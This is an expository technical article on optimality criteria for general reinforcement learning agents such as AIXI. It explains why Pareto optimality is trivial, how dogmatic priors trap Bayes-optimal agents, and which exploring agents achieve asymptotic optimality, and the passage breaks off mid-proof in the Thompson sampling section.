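# Asymptotic optimality and Pareto optimality for general reinforcement learning agents

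## Why does Pareto optimality fail to tell good agents from bad ones?

General reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error in an environment they initially know almost nothing about. The agent acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Most reinforcement learning research assumes that the environment has a simple form, for example that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past. The general theory does not. An agent that does not know its environment cannot act optimally in it from the first step, so the theory needs another definition of acting well.

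An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every possible environment and better in at least one. Asymptotic optimality instead requires that the agent's prospects approach the best attainable as time passes. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent, in 2000 and proved in 2002 that it is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every agent is Pareto optimal, including one that repeats a single action forever.

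### Agents, environments and value

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward after every history and action.

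A guessing game from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Hutter, has this form. Someone tosses two coins, the player guesses the number of heads, and a right guess earns a reward of 1. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. With coins that land heads nine times in ten, guessing "two" wins 81 per cent of rounds. Each bias is a different environment. A player who does not know the bias treats more than one environment as possible, and the set of these environments is called the environment class.

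The theory requires the true environment to belong to the class, so the class has to be large. The usual choice is all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) defends this as a weak assumption because current physical theories are computable and no evidence suggests that the universe is not.

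To compare policies one needs a single number for each policy in each environment. Rewards added up forever may sum to infinity, so each step $k$ gets a discount weight $\gamma_k \geq 0$, and the weights have a finite sum. Let $\Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \dots$ be the weight that remains from step $t$ on. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is then

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right],$$

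the expected discounted future reward divided by the remaining weight. The division keeps value between 0 and 1 at every step. Without it, value would shrink to zero under every policy in every environment, simply because less and less weight remains. $V^*_\nu$ stands for the highest value that any policy can reach in $\nu$, and $V^\pi_\nu$ without a history means value at the very start.

Discounting also determines how far ahead the agent has reason to look. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carries all but a small fraction of the remaining weight. Under geometric discounting, where $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for a constant $\gamma$ below 1, the horizon is the same at every age. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the next 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight. Under the discount $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$, the horizon grows with the agent's age, and at step 100 the agent must look about 900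 steps ahead to cover 90 per cent of the weight.

An agent that does not know which environment it is in can give every environment $\nu$ in the class a positive prior weight $w_\nu$ and form the Bayesian mixture $\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu$, which predicts each observation and reward by a weighted average over the class. As the history grows, Bayes' rule moves weight towards the environments that predicted it well. A Bayes-optimal agent follows the policy with the highest value in the mixture.

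AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for the class of all computable environments. (Strictly, the class is slightly larger and also includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.) Its prior is universal, meaning that every environment in the class gets a positive weight. The standard choice is $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where the Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight. No computer can run AIXI, so it is of interest as an ideal. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) called it "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", a claim that needs a standard of optimality to support it.

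### Where the criterion works

One policy dominates another in a class of environments if its starting value is at least as high in every environment and higher in at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no policy dominates it.

Pareto optimality can rule out bad policies when the class of environments is small. Take two bandits, which are environments without observations where the reward depends only on the latest action, like a row of slot machines. In bandit 1, arm A gives a reward of 1 and arm B gives 0. In bandit 2, A gives 0.6 and B gives 0.5. The policy "always A" has values 1 and 0.6, while "always B" has values 0 and 0.5. "Always A" therefore dominates "always B", and playing B forever is a mistake whatever prior the agent has over the two bandits.

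Against this background, Hutter's 2002 result looked valuable. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that a Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal in any class of environments. The proof is short. A policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments, $V^\pi_\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu$. If some policy dominated the Bayes-optimal one, it would do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Since every weight is positive, its average would then be strictly higher, which is impossible because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average by definition.

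Hutter modestly described Pareto optimality as "a necessary condition for an agent aiming to be optimal", but even a necessary condition is useful only if it rules out some agents.

### How every policy comes to pass

We can add a third environment to the two bandits. It gives reward 1 forever if the first action is B, and reward 0 forever otherwise. "Always A" scores 0 in this environment and "always B" scores 1, so "always A" no longer dominates "always B".

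"Always B" is not yet safe, though. The policy "B once, then always A" passes the new test as well and then goes on to do better in both bandits. To stop it, add a fourth environment, which pays 0 at the first step whatever the agent does, and from then on pays 1 forever if the second action is B and 0 forever if it is not. With geometric discounting at $\gamma = 0.9$, the first step carries a tenth of the total weight, and the starting values are these:

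| Policy | Bandit 1 | Bandit 2 | Test of step 1 | Test of step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B once, then always A | 0.9 | 0.59 | 1 | 0 |

Neither rival in the table dominates "always B" any longer, but a policy that starts with B and switches to A only if the first reward was 0.5 does. It behaves like "always B" everywhere except in bandit 2, where it earns more. Adding an environment that gives a first reward of 0.5 and then rewards B over A on the second action stops this policy from dominating. Each history after which a rival might act differently from "always B" needs a test like this, in an environment that first reproduces that history. A class of four environments is too small to include all these tests, but the class of all computable environments includes them.

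Leike and Hutter turn this into a general proof. Suppose that a policy $\tilde\pi$ dominates an arbitrary policy $\pi$. Then $\tilde\pi$ has a strictly higher value than $\pi$ in at least one environment $\rho$. So there is a first history $h'$, of length $k-1$, that both policies can produce, after which they choose different actions and from which $\tilde\pi$ has the higher value in $\rho$.

Leike and Hutter call the following environment $\mu$ a "buddy" of $\pi$. For its first $k-1$ steps, $\mu$ returns the observations and rewards recorded in $h'$. If the agent's next action is the one $\pi$ takes after $h'$, $\mu$ gives a reward of 1 forever; otherwise it gives 0 forever.

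Both policies behave identically for the first $k-1$ steps of $\mu$ and collect the same rewards. From step $k$ on, $\pi$ collects the maximum reward and the rival collects nothing. Their starting values therefore differ by $\Gamma_k/\Gamma_1$, the share of the total discount weight that is left at step $k$. That share is positive, since otherwise the rival could not have gained anything in $\rho$ from that point on. So $\pi$ has a higher value than the rival in $\mu$, and the rival does not dominate it. Because the argument assumes nothing about $\pi$, it shows that every policy is Pareto optimal.

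The argument requires $\mu$ to be in the class, so a program must be able to reward agreement with AIXI. This is possible even though AIXI is not computable, because the program never has to run the policy. It stores only a finite list of observations and rewards and the name of one action. A program exists for any such finite data, even if nobody can work out which action to write into it.

The original theorem covered deterministic policies. Leike extended it to stochastic policies by using a buddy environment that rewards an action $\pi$ takes with higher probability than the other policy does. The advantage of $\pi$ is then the difference between the two probabilities, multiplied by the probability of reaching the history where the policies diverge and by the remaining discount weight.

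Restricting the class to simpler environments does not help much either. A buddy needs only a counter to step through the recorded history and two final states, one that gives reward 1 and one that gives reward 0. This makes it a finite-state partially observable Markov decision process, an environment with finitely many hidden states that the agent sees only through its observations and rewards. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal in the class of all such environments too. The construction depends on a choice that no later action can undo, so the proof does not cover classes in which every mistake can be repaired.

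Hutter's 2002 theorem is still true, but in the class of environments AIXI was designed for, it gives no reason to prefer AIXI to an agent that always takes the same action. Surveys of AIXI still cite the theorem, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists Pareto optimality among the "nice optimality results" for Bayesian agents.

### Weighting the environments

Pareto optimality fails because a rival dominates an agent only if it does at least as well in every environment. A rival that does worse in even one buddy environment can't dominate the agent, however contrived that environment is and however much the rival gains elsewhere. The obvious fix is to let gains in some environments offset losses in others.

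Hutter's 2002 paper already contained such a notion. A policy $\pi$ is balanced Pareto optimal if, for every other policy $\tilde\pi$,

$$\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\left(V^{\pi}_{\nu} - V^{\tilde\pi}_{\nu}\right) \geq 0,$$

so that no rival's weighted gains exceed its weighted losses. The weights act as exchange rates. Suppose a rival does worse than the Bayes-optimal policy in just one environment, of weight 1/4, and loses 0.01 there. In another environment, of weight 1/64, it can then gain at most sixteen times as much, or 0.16. Under the simplicity prior this means that a small sacrifice in a simple environment may buy a larger gain in a complicated one, while a sacrifice in a complicated environment buys very little in a simple one.

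The same quantity appears in the literature as a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter took intelligence to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and in *Universal Intelligence* they turned the phrase into a formula. With discounting written out, the Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy is

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu = V^\pi_\xi .$$

A policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the highest score on this measure. AIXI achieves this score and most policies do not, so balanced Pareto optimality is not trivial in the way Pareto optimality is. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adopts the measure as a formal definition of machine intelligence, with AIXI as the upper bound.

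But AIXI comes first because the contest uses AIXI's own prior to keep score. Leike and Hutter show how badly it can do under another. Let $a_1$ be the first action that AIXI takes under its prior. Define an environment $\nu$ in which $a_1$ leads to reward 0 forever and every other first action leads to reward 1 forever. Then form a new mixture,

$$\xi' = (1-\varepsilon)\,\nu + \varepsilon\,\xi .$$

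This is again a universal mixture, because every environment keeps at least the fraction $\varepsilon$ of its old weight. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, then $\nu$ carries 99 per cent of the weight. AIXI earns nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in the remainder, so its score is at most 0.01. Any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Actions after the first can change a policy's score by at most 0.01.

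For any computable policy and any positive margin, some universal prior puts that policy within the margin of the top score. Leike and Hutter point out that this includes the policy of doing nothing. They prove the result with what they call a dogmatic prior, which puts heavy weight on environments that punish any departure from the chosen policy. If the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps, there is also a universal prior under which every policy is optimal. This prior comes from a programming language in which each program begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions. Averaged over all such strings, the actions don't affect the agent's expected reward.

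### Can one prior be the right one?

The choice of prior matters more for AIXI than for Solomonoff induction, the predictive theory on which AIXI builds. Both use Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on a universal Turing machine, in effect the language in which programs are written. In Solomonoff induction, changing the machine alters the number of wrong predictions only by a constant, although *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the error bounds as "finite but arbitrarily large on any particular sequence". A predictor eventually recovers because it sees the correct answer after every guess, but an agent cannot recover once its reward is permanently 0. Leike and Hutter conclude that no comparable bound can hold for AIXI.

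Perhaps some machines are more natural than others. The priors in these proofs do look contrived, but it is harder to say what disqualifies them. One could require that the chosen machine be able to imitate an ordinary reference machine with only slightly longer programs, but the machine behind a dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ needs only 7 extra bits to do so. One could also require a short translation in the other direction, which limits how complicated the favoured policy can be but leaves open which machine should serve as the reference. Markus Müller tried to avoid that question in 2010 by letting machines simulate one another and looking for a stable distribution over them, but no such distribution exists. *From AGI to ASI* calls the universal prior mathematically motivated and "not an arbitrary choice". That is a fair defence of favouring simple environments, but it does not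 determine which machine to use, a choice that *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls "highly nontrivial".

The online essay *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, by a researcher who works on the theory, instead accepts the dependence on the choice of machine. It argues that no prior is perfectly ignorant, that the choice of machine "encodes some knowledge", and that an agent with bad background knowledge will unsurprisingly act badly. This seems right as advice to someone who already has a prior they trust, since maximising expected value under that prior is sensible. But it gives up the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent *unbiased* agent. Two people with different universal priors can each certify their own agent as optimal and the other's as close to worthless, and balanced Pareto optimality cannot settle which agent is better.

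A better criterion has to exclude some policies even when the class contains every computable environment, and it must not depend on the prior. Leike considers several candidates and rejects all but asymptotic optimality. He rules out acting optimally from the first step, for instance, because the agent would have to know the environment already. Both Pareto notions evaluate a policy before the agent has seen anything, so a single rigged first move can decide the result. Asymptotic optimality instead compares the agent's value late in its life with the best value still attainable from where it has ended up.

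## What does asymptotic optimality demand, and which agents cannot meet it?

Let $\mu$ be the true environment and $h_{<t}$ the history that a policy $\pi$ has actually produced in it. The gap at step $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}),$$

the best value still attainable minus the value of carrying on with $\pi$. A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if this gap vanishes over time, whichever environment of the class is the true one. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a strong and a weak version, and later work added a third.

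| Version | Condition, for every $\mu$ in the class |
|---|---|
| Strong | $\Delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1 |
| Weak | $\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\Delta_k \to 0$ with probability 1 |
| In mean | $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t] \to 0$ |

The policy "always B" is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, but it fails all three conditions. In the bandit where A gives 1 and B gives 0, its gap is 1 at every step. The conditions don't involve a prior, so choosing different weights can't make the policy satisfy them. They also set no deadline, so a policy that needs a trillion steps to learn can still satisfy them.

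### How the three versions differ

Under the strong version, the gap eventually falls below any given margin and stays there. Strong optimality implies the other two versions. If a sequence goes to zero, so do its running averages, and because the gap lies between 0 and 1, its expected value also goes to zero.

A weakly optimal policy may keep making mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough. Suppose the gap is 1/2 at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 at all others. By step 1,024 there have been ten such steps, and the average gap is about 0.005. The average tends to 0, so the policy is weakly optimal, but it is not optimal in mean because the expected gap keeps returning to 1/2.

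Conversely, a policy can be optimal in mean but not weakly optimal, though this requires randomness. In one example, block $n$ runs from step $2^n$ to step $2^{n+1}-1$, and the gap throughout the block is 1/2 with probability $1/n$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other blocks. The expected gap in block $n$ is $1/(2n)$, which goes to zero. But the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ is infinite, so with probability 1 there are infinitely many bad blocks, where the gap is 1/2. Each block is longer than all the time before it, so the average gap is at least 1/4 at the end of every bad block and does not converge to zero.

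Lattimore and Hutter admit that the weak version looks "somewhat more arbitrary" than the strong one. They wanted to allow a vanishing fraction of serious errors because they believed an agent cannot learn its environment without making some. A stricter condition could allow fewer errors, but they chose the weakest condition of this form that still made sense to them.

### Only the agent's own history counts

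In 2002, Hutter used a stricter condition called self-optimisation. A policy is self-optimising if its value approaches the optimum in every environment of the class after any sequence of past actions, including actions the policy did not choose. Asymptotic optimality requires this convergence only on the history that the policy itself generates.

The difference matters even in a class of two environments. In both, each safe action gives reward 1/2. The first risky action leads to reward 1 forever in the lucky environment and reward 0 forever in the unlucky one. Suppose a policy is given a history of a million safe actions, which fits both environments equally well. Let $X$ be the expected share of the remaining discount weight that falls on the policy's first risky action and all later steps. The gap between the optimal value and the policy's value is then $(1-X)/2$ in the lucky environment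 and $X/2$ in the unlucky one. The two gaps add up to 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more. The same bound holds after any longer history of safe actions, so no policy is self-optimising in this class.

Asymptotic optimality, by contrast, is easy to achieve here. The agent takes the risky action at the first step. In the lucky environment, it then collects 1 forever. In the unlucky one, it collects 0 forever, but no policy could do better from there, so the gap is zero.

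Hutter introduced the stricter condition because it yields a strong theorem about Bayes-optimal agents. If any policy $\tilde\pi$ is self-optimising in a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_\xi$ is too. Write $w_\nu(h)$ for the weight of environment $\nu$ after history $h$. With all values taken at $h$,

$$w_\mu(h)\left(V^*_\mu - V^{\pi_\xi}_\mu\right) \;\leq\; \sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\left(V^*_\nu - V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu\right).$$

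The left side is one term of the weighted sum of gaps for the Bayes-optimal policy. The full sum is no larger than the sum for $\tilde\pi$ on the right, because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest value in the mixture. If $\tilde\pi$ is self-optimising, the right side goes to zero. The weight of the true environment stays above some positive number with probability 1, so the Bayes-optimal policy's gap in that environment must also go to zero.

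The class of all computable environments contains both the lucky and the unlucky environment, so no policy is self-optimising in it and the theorem does not apply. Hutter still conjectured in his 2005 book on AIXI that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in this class.

### Why Bayes-optimal agents stop exploring

Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent considers only the two environments above and assigns the lucky one a prior probability of 0.1. The risky action then has an expected value of 0.1 and the safe action has a value of 0.5, so the agent plays safe. It receives a reward of 0.5, which was equally probable in both environments, so its belief stays at 0.1. It therefore faces the same choice at every step and always plays safe. If the environment is the lucky one, the agent earns 0.5 less than it could at every step, and so fails all three versions of asymptotic optimality.

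This agent would have taken the risk if its prior probability had been above 0.5, so the example leaves open whether AIXI could be asymptotically optimal with a well-chosen prior. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it cannot. His result covers AIXI as it was then defined, agents with an infinite horizon, and every static prior, meaning one that the designer fixes at the start and only Bayes' rule revises. According to Lattimore and Hutter, no such agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, which refutes Hutter's conjecture.

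*Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (Orseau, 2013) considers any computable discount function and any class that includes all computable environments. It proves that for every Bayes-optimal agent there is an environment in which, with probability 1, the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value is exactly 1/2 from some step on.

The proof starts from an environment $\mu$ with two actions. One gives a reward of 1/2. The other, taken at step $t$, sends the agent on a detour with reward 0 that lasts until only a fraction $1/t$ of the discount weight from step $t$ onward is left. With geometric discounting at $\gamma = 0.9$, a detour that starts at step 100 lasts 44 steps.

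Suppose the agent took such detours infinitely often. Its true value at the start of each would be at most $1/t$. A Bayes-optimal agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, so the estimates at those steps would also have to approach zero. But $\mu$ is deterministic and has predicted everything correctly, so its weight never drops below its prior weight $w_\mu$. The agent could get value 1/2 in $\mu$ by staying put, so the estimated value of its Bayes-optimal policy is always at least $w_\mu/2$. This is a contradiction, so after some step $t_0$ the agent never takes a detour again.

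Now suppose the true environment matches $\mu$ until $t_0$ and afterwards gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that tries the other action. The agent's experience is the same as before, so it behaves the same way and never discovers this reward. A prior that makes the agent more curious can delay $t_0$ but cannot eliminate it. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

His 2013 paper adds that AIXI's behaviour in such cases is "still the most rational one". This is hard to dispute in the example with the risky action, because anyone who puts the chance of success at 0.1 should decline the gamble. But asymptotic optimality requires the agent to take it eventually.

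### A threat that experience cannot weaken

The dogmatic prior of Leike and Hutter produces the same standstill around almost any computable policy $\pi$. Take an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and define an environment $\rho$ that produces the same observations and rewards as $\xi$ for as long as the agent obeys $\pi$, and gives reward 0 forever after the first disobedient action. The new mixture is

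$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

(The two weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows. Only their ratio matters here.)

While the agent obeys, $\rho$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so the weight of $\rho$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and the weight of $\xi$ at $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, however long it obeys. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these are about 0.909 and 0.091. A disobedient action earns nothing in $\rho$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its value is at most 0.091. The value of obeying is the value of $\pi$ in $\xi$. As long as that is above 0.1, obeying is the only optimal action.

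Suppose one arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 0.2 and the other always gives 0.9. An agent with a dogmatic prior for the first arm keeps choosing it as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.1 from that arm, and its gap from the optimum is then 0.7 at every step. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make this agent follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

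### What a Bayes-optimal agent still learns

Even so, in any environment of the class, the value a Bayes-optimal agent expects from its own policy converges to the policy's true value with probability 1. The agent that always plays safe correctly expects 1/2. It remains ignorant only about the actions it does not take. If another policy chose the actions for a while and explored thoroughly enough, the Bayes-optimal agent could learn what it needs from that history.

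A Bayes-optimal agent does explore enough by itself in an important class of environments. In a Markov decision process, the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation, called the state, and the latest action. Hutter calls such a process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. He proved in 2002 that a Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimising in any countable class of ergodic Markov decision processes, provided the agent's effective horizon grows without limit.

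His general theorem meant that he only had to find some other policy that is self-optimising. His candidate ignores everything that happened before step $t$. It acts at random for a while, uses the results to estimate how actions change the state, and from then on follows the best policy for those estimates. This works after any history because the agent can still reach every state in an ergodic process.

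The random phase must be long enough to give good estimates but use up little of the remaining discount weight, which requires a growing horizon. Under a discount close to $1/t^2$, 100 random steps at step 10,000 use up about 1 per cent of the remaining weight, while 1,000 random steps at step 1,000,000 use up only about a tenth of a per cent. Under geometric discounting the horizon never grows, so a random phase of a given length uses up the same share of the remaining weight whenever it occurs, and the argument fails. The theorem fails too, since a dogmatic prior can then trap the agent even in ergodic processes.

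### Limits on every deterministic policy

Orseau's theorems concern Bayes-optimal agents. Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any agent could do better, and proved three impossibility results for the class of all deterministic computable environments. They also consider only deterministic policies, so each history leads to one action.

Their first result is that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal under any computable discount function. The proof uses an environment with two actions, in which "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. Take geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$. A policy that is about to play down three times in a row has a value of at most about 0.36, against an optimum of 0.5. A strongly optimal policy can't fall this far short infinitely often, so after some step $T$ it never plays down three times in a row.

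A second environment differs from the first only after step $T$. Up still gives 1/2 and down still gives 0, except that the third down in a row gives 1, as does every down after that. The policy never plays three downs in a row after step $T$, so it gets the same rewards as before and has a value of at most 0.5. Playing down forever has a value of at least 0.81, so the gap is at least 0.31 at every step after $T$. For other discount functions, Lattimore and Hutter require a run of downs that covers a quarter of the remaining weight before the reward begins, and the gap is then at least 1/4.

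In their summary, strong asymptotic optimality "essentially implies exploration must eventually cease", and after that the environment can change unnoticed. This holds for deterministic policies, but a randomized policy can keep exploring. For example, it can play down with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at each step $t$, independently of its earlier actions. Three downs in a row then have a probability of about $1/t$, which is large enough for them to happen infinitely often. Because value averages over future coin tosses, the gap at step $t$ in the original environment is at most $t^{-1/3}/2$, which goes to zero. A deterministic policy loses value when it is about to play a run of downs, because the whole run is already fixed, whereas the randomized policy is never likely to be at the start of one. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* constructs an agent that is strongly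 asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, when its horizon is bounded.

The second result is that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal, whatever the discount function. The counterexample is an environment that runs the policy's program at each step and gives a reward of 1 for any action other than the one the program chooses. The policy always receives 0 when it could receive 1, so its gap is always 1. Unlike a buddy environment, this one must compute the policy's action at every step, so it is computable only if the policy is.

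Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a computable policy with a source of random numbers could be asymptotically optimal, though they thought it unlikely. A small change to their environment rules it out. With two actions, the changed environment estimates the policy's probability of taking each one to within 0.1, then gives a reward of 1 for the action with the lower estimate and 0 for the other. The policy's average reward is then at most 0.6 per step, which is always at least 0.4 below the optimum.

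It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The hostile environment is about as complex as the policy it defeats, and Lattimore and Hutter note that the world does not generally seem adversarial in this way. They are more concerned about environments that contain another learning agent, since each agent could then gain by becoming more complex than the other. There are also degrees of incomputability. *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2018) describes a weakly asymptotically optimal agent that is limit computable. This means a program can keep revising its guess at the agent's next action and eventually settle on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has. AIXI itself is not limit computable, so in this respect weak asymptotic optimality is easier to reach than Bayes-optimality.

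The third result is that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal under the discount $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$. Under this discount, the weight remaining at step $t$ is $1/t$, and half of it lies in the next $t$ steps, so the agent looks further ahead as $t$ grows.

The proof again uses the actions up and down, but now down gives a reward of 1/4 instead of 0, and the hidden reward appears only after an unbroken run of downs from some step $t$ to step $2t$. An agent that starts looking at step 1,000 has to keep choosing down until step 2,000. If the reward isn't there, the search has taken up half of the agent's steps so far, and the average gap when it ends is still at least 1/64. A weakly optimal policy can therefore make only finitely many such searches. If the reward becomes available after the last one, the policy misses it and has a gap of at least 1/8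 from then on. Lattimore proved in 2013 that the same happens under every discount function whose horizon does not grow more slowly than the agent's age.

A long horizon therefore helps in an ergodic Markov decision process, where a short experiment reveals everything the agent needs and the reward lost to it matters less the further ahead the agent looks. A long horizon hurts in the class of all computable environments, because the agent may have to experiment for as long as the horizon itself to find a reward. Under geometric discounting the horizon's length is fixed, so these experiments can become a vanishing fraction of the agent's life, which allowed Lattimore and Hutter to construct a weakly asymptotically optimal policy for that case.

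## Which agents are asymptotically optimal, and how do they explore?

A Bayes-optimal agent can fail all three versions of asymptotic optimality because it stops exploring once it expects exploration to reduce its total reward. Researchers have since constructed agents that never stop exploring but do so rarely enough that their value still approaches the optimum. The table lists the main ones.

| Agent | Year | Guarantee | Condition on the effective horizon |
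|---|---|---|---|
| Burst-exploring agent | 2011 | Weak, in deterministic environments | Fixed (geometric discounting) |
| BayesExp | 2013 | Weak | Grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | 2016 | In mean | None |
| Inq | 2019 | Strong | Bounded |
| AIQI | 2026 | Strong, up to a chosen error | Bounded (geometric or faster discounting) |

### Random bursts

Lattimore and Hutter built their 2011 agent for deterministic computable environments. The agent has a fixed list of all environments in the class, and it normally follows the optimal policy for the first one that agrees with everything it has seen. At each step $n$, with probability $1/n$, it starts exploring, taking random actions for about $\log n$ steps. By step $n$ it has spent about $(\log n)^2/2$ steps exploring on average, or roughly 100 of the first million.

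The proof that this is enough starts from the fact that the agent only moves down the list and never passes the true environment, which always agrees with the history. So the agent eventually settles on some environment $\nu$. Suppose the optimal policy for $\nu$ leaves a substantial gap on a lasting fraction of steps. At each of these steps, following the policy that is optimal in the true environment for some fixed number $h$ of steps would produce an observation or reward that contradicts $\nu$.

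The probabilities $1/n$ sum to infinity over these steps, so infinitely many bursts start there, and all but the earliest last longer than $h$ steps. With two actions and $h = 10$, random actions match the optimal ones for ten steps about once in 1,000 tries. Given infinitely many tries, one succeeds with probability 1 and rules out $\nu$. This contradicts the agent having settled on $\nu$ for good.

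Exploring in single random steps with the same probability would not be enough. Suppose a reward appears only after two downs in a row, and the agent plays up whenever it is not exploring. The probability that it explores with down at both step $n$ and step $n+1$ is about $1/(4n^2)$. These probabilities add up to only about 0.4 over the agent's life, so it makes finitely many such attempts and misses a reward that becomes available after the last one. Even the randomized policy from the previous section, which keeps making runs of three downs, makes only finitely many runs of four. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues write in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that the agent "needs to explore infinitely often for the duration of an effective horizon".

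Under geometric discounting the horizon is fixed, so bursts of length $\log n$ eventually cover it. Lattimore and Hutter expected the method to extend to horizons that grow more slowly than $\log t$, and expected similar bursts to make AIXI weakly optimal.

### Exploring for information

Picking the first environment that agrees with the history does not work in stochastic environments, because the history may not rule out the wrong ones. For example, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten can produce any sequence of tosses. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, uses posterior weights instead. It follows the Bayes-optimal policy most of the time and explores when it can learn enough from exploring.

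The agent measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its posterior weights. Eight equally likely environments give an entropy of 3 bits, and certainty gives 0. The information gain of a plan is how much the agent expects the plan to reduce this entropy. In the pseudocode in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter), the agent compares the highest information gain available with a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that shrinks to zero. If the gain is above the threshold, the agent follows the most informative plan for one effective horizon. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

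An agent whose prior has finite entropy can only learn a limited amount. Suppose the prior has an entropy of 10 bits and the threshold stays at or above 0.01 bits for the first million steps. Averaged over the prior, the agent starts at most 1,000 bursts in that time. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and bursts of 44 steps, exploration takes up at most 4.4 per cent of the million steps. If the threshold shrinks slowly enough, this share goes to zero.

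Once no plan is expected to yield much information, the mixture must predict the results of every plan well, including plans the agent does not follow, so the Bayes-optimal action is close to optimal in the true environment. The horizon has to grow more slowly than the agent's age, because each burst of exploration lasts a whole horizon and would otherwise take up a constant share of the agent's life.

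An agent could also explore by seeking improbable observations, but Aslanides and colleagues point out that such an agent can keep watching a source of random noise forever. An agent that seeks information gain avoids this problem because once it knows a source is random, it learns nothing more by watching it. But Leike and colleagues object that BayesExp has to understand every part of the environment, even parts it already knows give low reward.

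### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling explores by acting on a guess about which environment is the true one. William Thompson proposed the method for bandits in 1933. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, extended it to any countable class of environments, including stochastic ones. Their agent repeats two steps:

1. Draw an environment $\rho$ at random, with probability equal to its current posterior weight.
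2. Follow the optimal policy for $\rho$ for one effective horizon, leaving out a fraction of the discount weight that shrinks to zero over time.

The agent in the earlier example gave the lucky environment a probability of 0.1 and therefore played safe forever. With the same prior, Thompson sampling draws the lucky environment one time in ten and then takes the risky action. If it draws the unlucky one, it plays safe for a horizon, learns nothing and draws again with the same odds. After 50 draws, the probability that it has not taken the risky action is about 0.5 per cent.

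Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap goes to zero in every environment of the class, for any discount function. The proof first shows that the posterior weights converge. The true environment $\mu$ keeps a positive weight, and nearly all of the posterior weight ends up on finitely many environments whose weights stay above some positive number $w$. The predictions of these environments under the agent's own policy must converge, because otherwise the agent's observations would shift weight from one environment to another.

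The survivors' predictions must also converge under each other's optimal policies, since the agent keeps trying these policies. At each draw, it picks any given survivor with probability at least $w$. One horizon may include a second draw, so the agent follows that survivor's optimal policy for the whole horizon with probability at least $w^2$. If $D$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two survivors assign to any event under this policy, then their probabilities for some event under Thompson sampling differ by at least $w^2 D$. With $w = 0.1$, if their probabilities for every event differ by less than 0.0001 under Thompson sampling, they differ by less than 0.01 under the optimal policy.

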